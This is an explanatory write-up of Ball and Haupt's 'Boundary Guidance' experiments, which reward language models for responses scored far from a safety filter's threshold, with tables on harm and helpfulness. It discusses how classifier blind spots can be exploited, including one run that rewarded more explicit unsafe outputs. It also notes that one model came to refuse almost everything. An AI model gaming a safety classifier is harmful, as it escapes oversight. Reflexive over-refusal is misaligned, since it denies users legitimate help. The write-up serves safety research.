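Here u is a reward model's score for helpfulness. The second term is 0.49 both for a response with t = 0.01 and for one with t = 0.99, so only u can give the safe one a higher score.

Ball and Haupt trained four models on 7,880 prompts, a mix of ordinary instructions, harmful questions and attempts to get around a chatbot's safety training. They tested each model with the filter. GPT-4.1 rated the responses for harm from 0 to 3 and for helpfulness from 1 to 4, and a blocked response automatically received the lowest score for both.

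| Model | Harm before | Harm after | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

Harm fell in all four models. The gains in helpfulness were statistically significant for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma, but the changes for the other two models were not. Training also moved scores away from the threshold, as intended. On the prompts designed to get around safety training, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's responses that scored below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 87% to 97%.

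It is less clear that moving away from the threshold caused the improvement. When Ball and Haupt trained the models on the helpfulness reward alone, Qwen2.5-7B reached a harm score of 0.03 and Qwen2.5-14B reached 0.05, about the same as with Boundary Guidance. Only Gemma was clearly safer with the extra term, at 0.04 compared with 0.11. The experiments also don't include a model trained simply to avoid the filter, the practice the paper criticises.

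Although the averages don't show it, helpfulness on harmful prompts fell for the three larger models. For Qwen2.5-14B, it fell from 2.89 to 2.56. Some of that drop may be desirable, since refusing to help with something dangerous counts as unhelpful.

Ball and Haupt also trained models on the distance from the threshold alone. The smallest model ended up refusing almost everything. Qwen2.5-7B did well with Llama Guard 2, but its helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10 when a 2-billion-parameter classifier replaced Llama Guard 2. With a different training algorithm, harm hardly changed.

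All of the results come from single training runs. Responses were limited to 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words, so the tests can't show what happens when a long answer turns harmful near the end. The results also depended on which language model judged the responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash still rated the versions trained without a helpfulness reward as less harmful, but it rated the Qwen2.5-7B version 0.24 points less helpful than the original model, whereas GPT-4.1 had rated it 0.03 points more helpful.

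Moving responses away from the threshold doesn't protect against the classifier's confident mistakes. If the classifier gives a kind of harmful text a score of 0.02, Boundary Guidance rewards the model for writing more of it, much as a reranker favours an overrated reply. Ball and Haupt acknowledge this risk, and leave open what would happen if developers trained a model with one classifier and deployed it with another.

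In another experiment, they rewarded models for writing more plainly unsafe responses to unsafe prompts, on the theory that the filter would then catch them. The filter blocked 305 of Qwen2.5-14B's responses, up from 33, but the harm score still rose from 0.14 to 0.27 because some of the more explicit responses got through. This reward also makes safety depend on the filter staying on, since without it users would have seen the 305 blocked responses as well.
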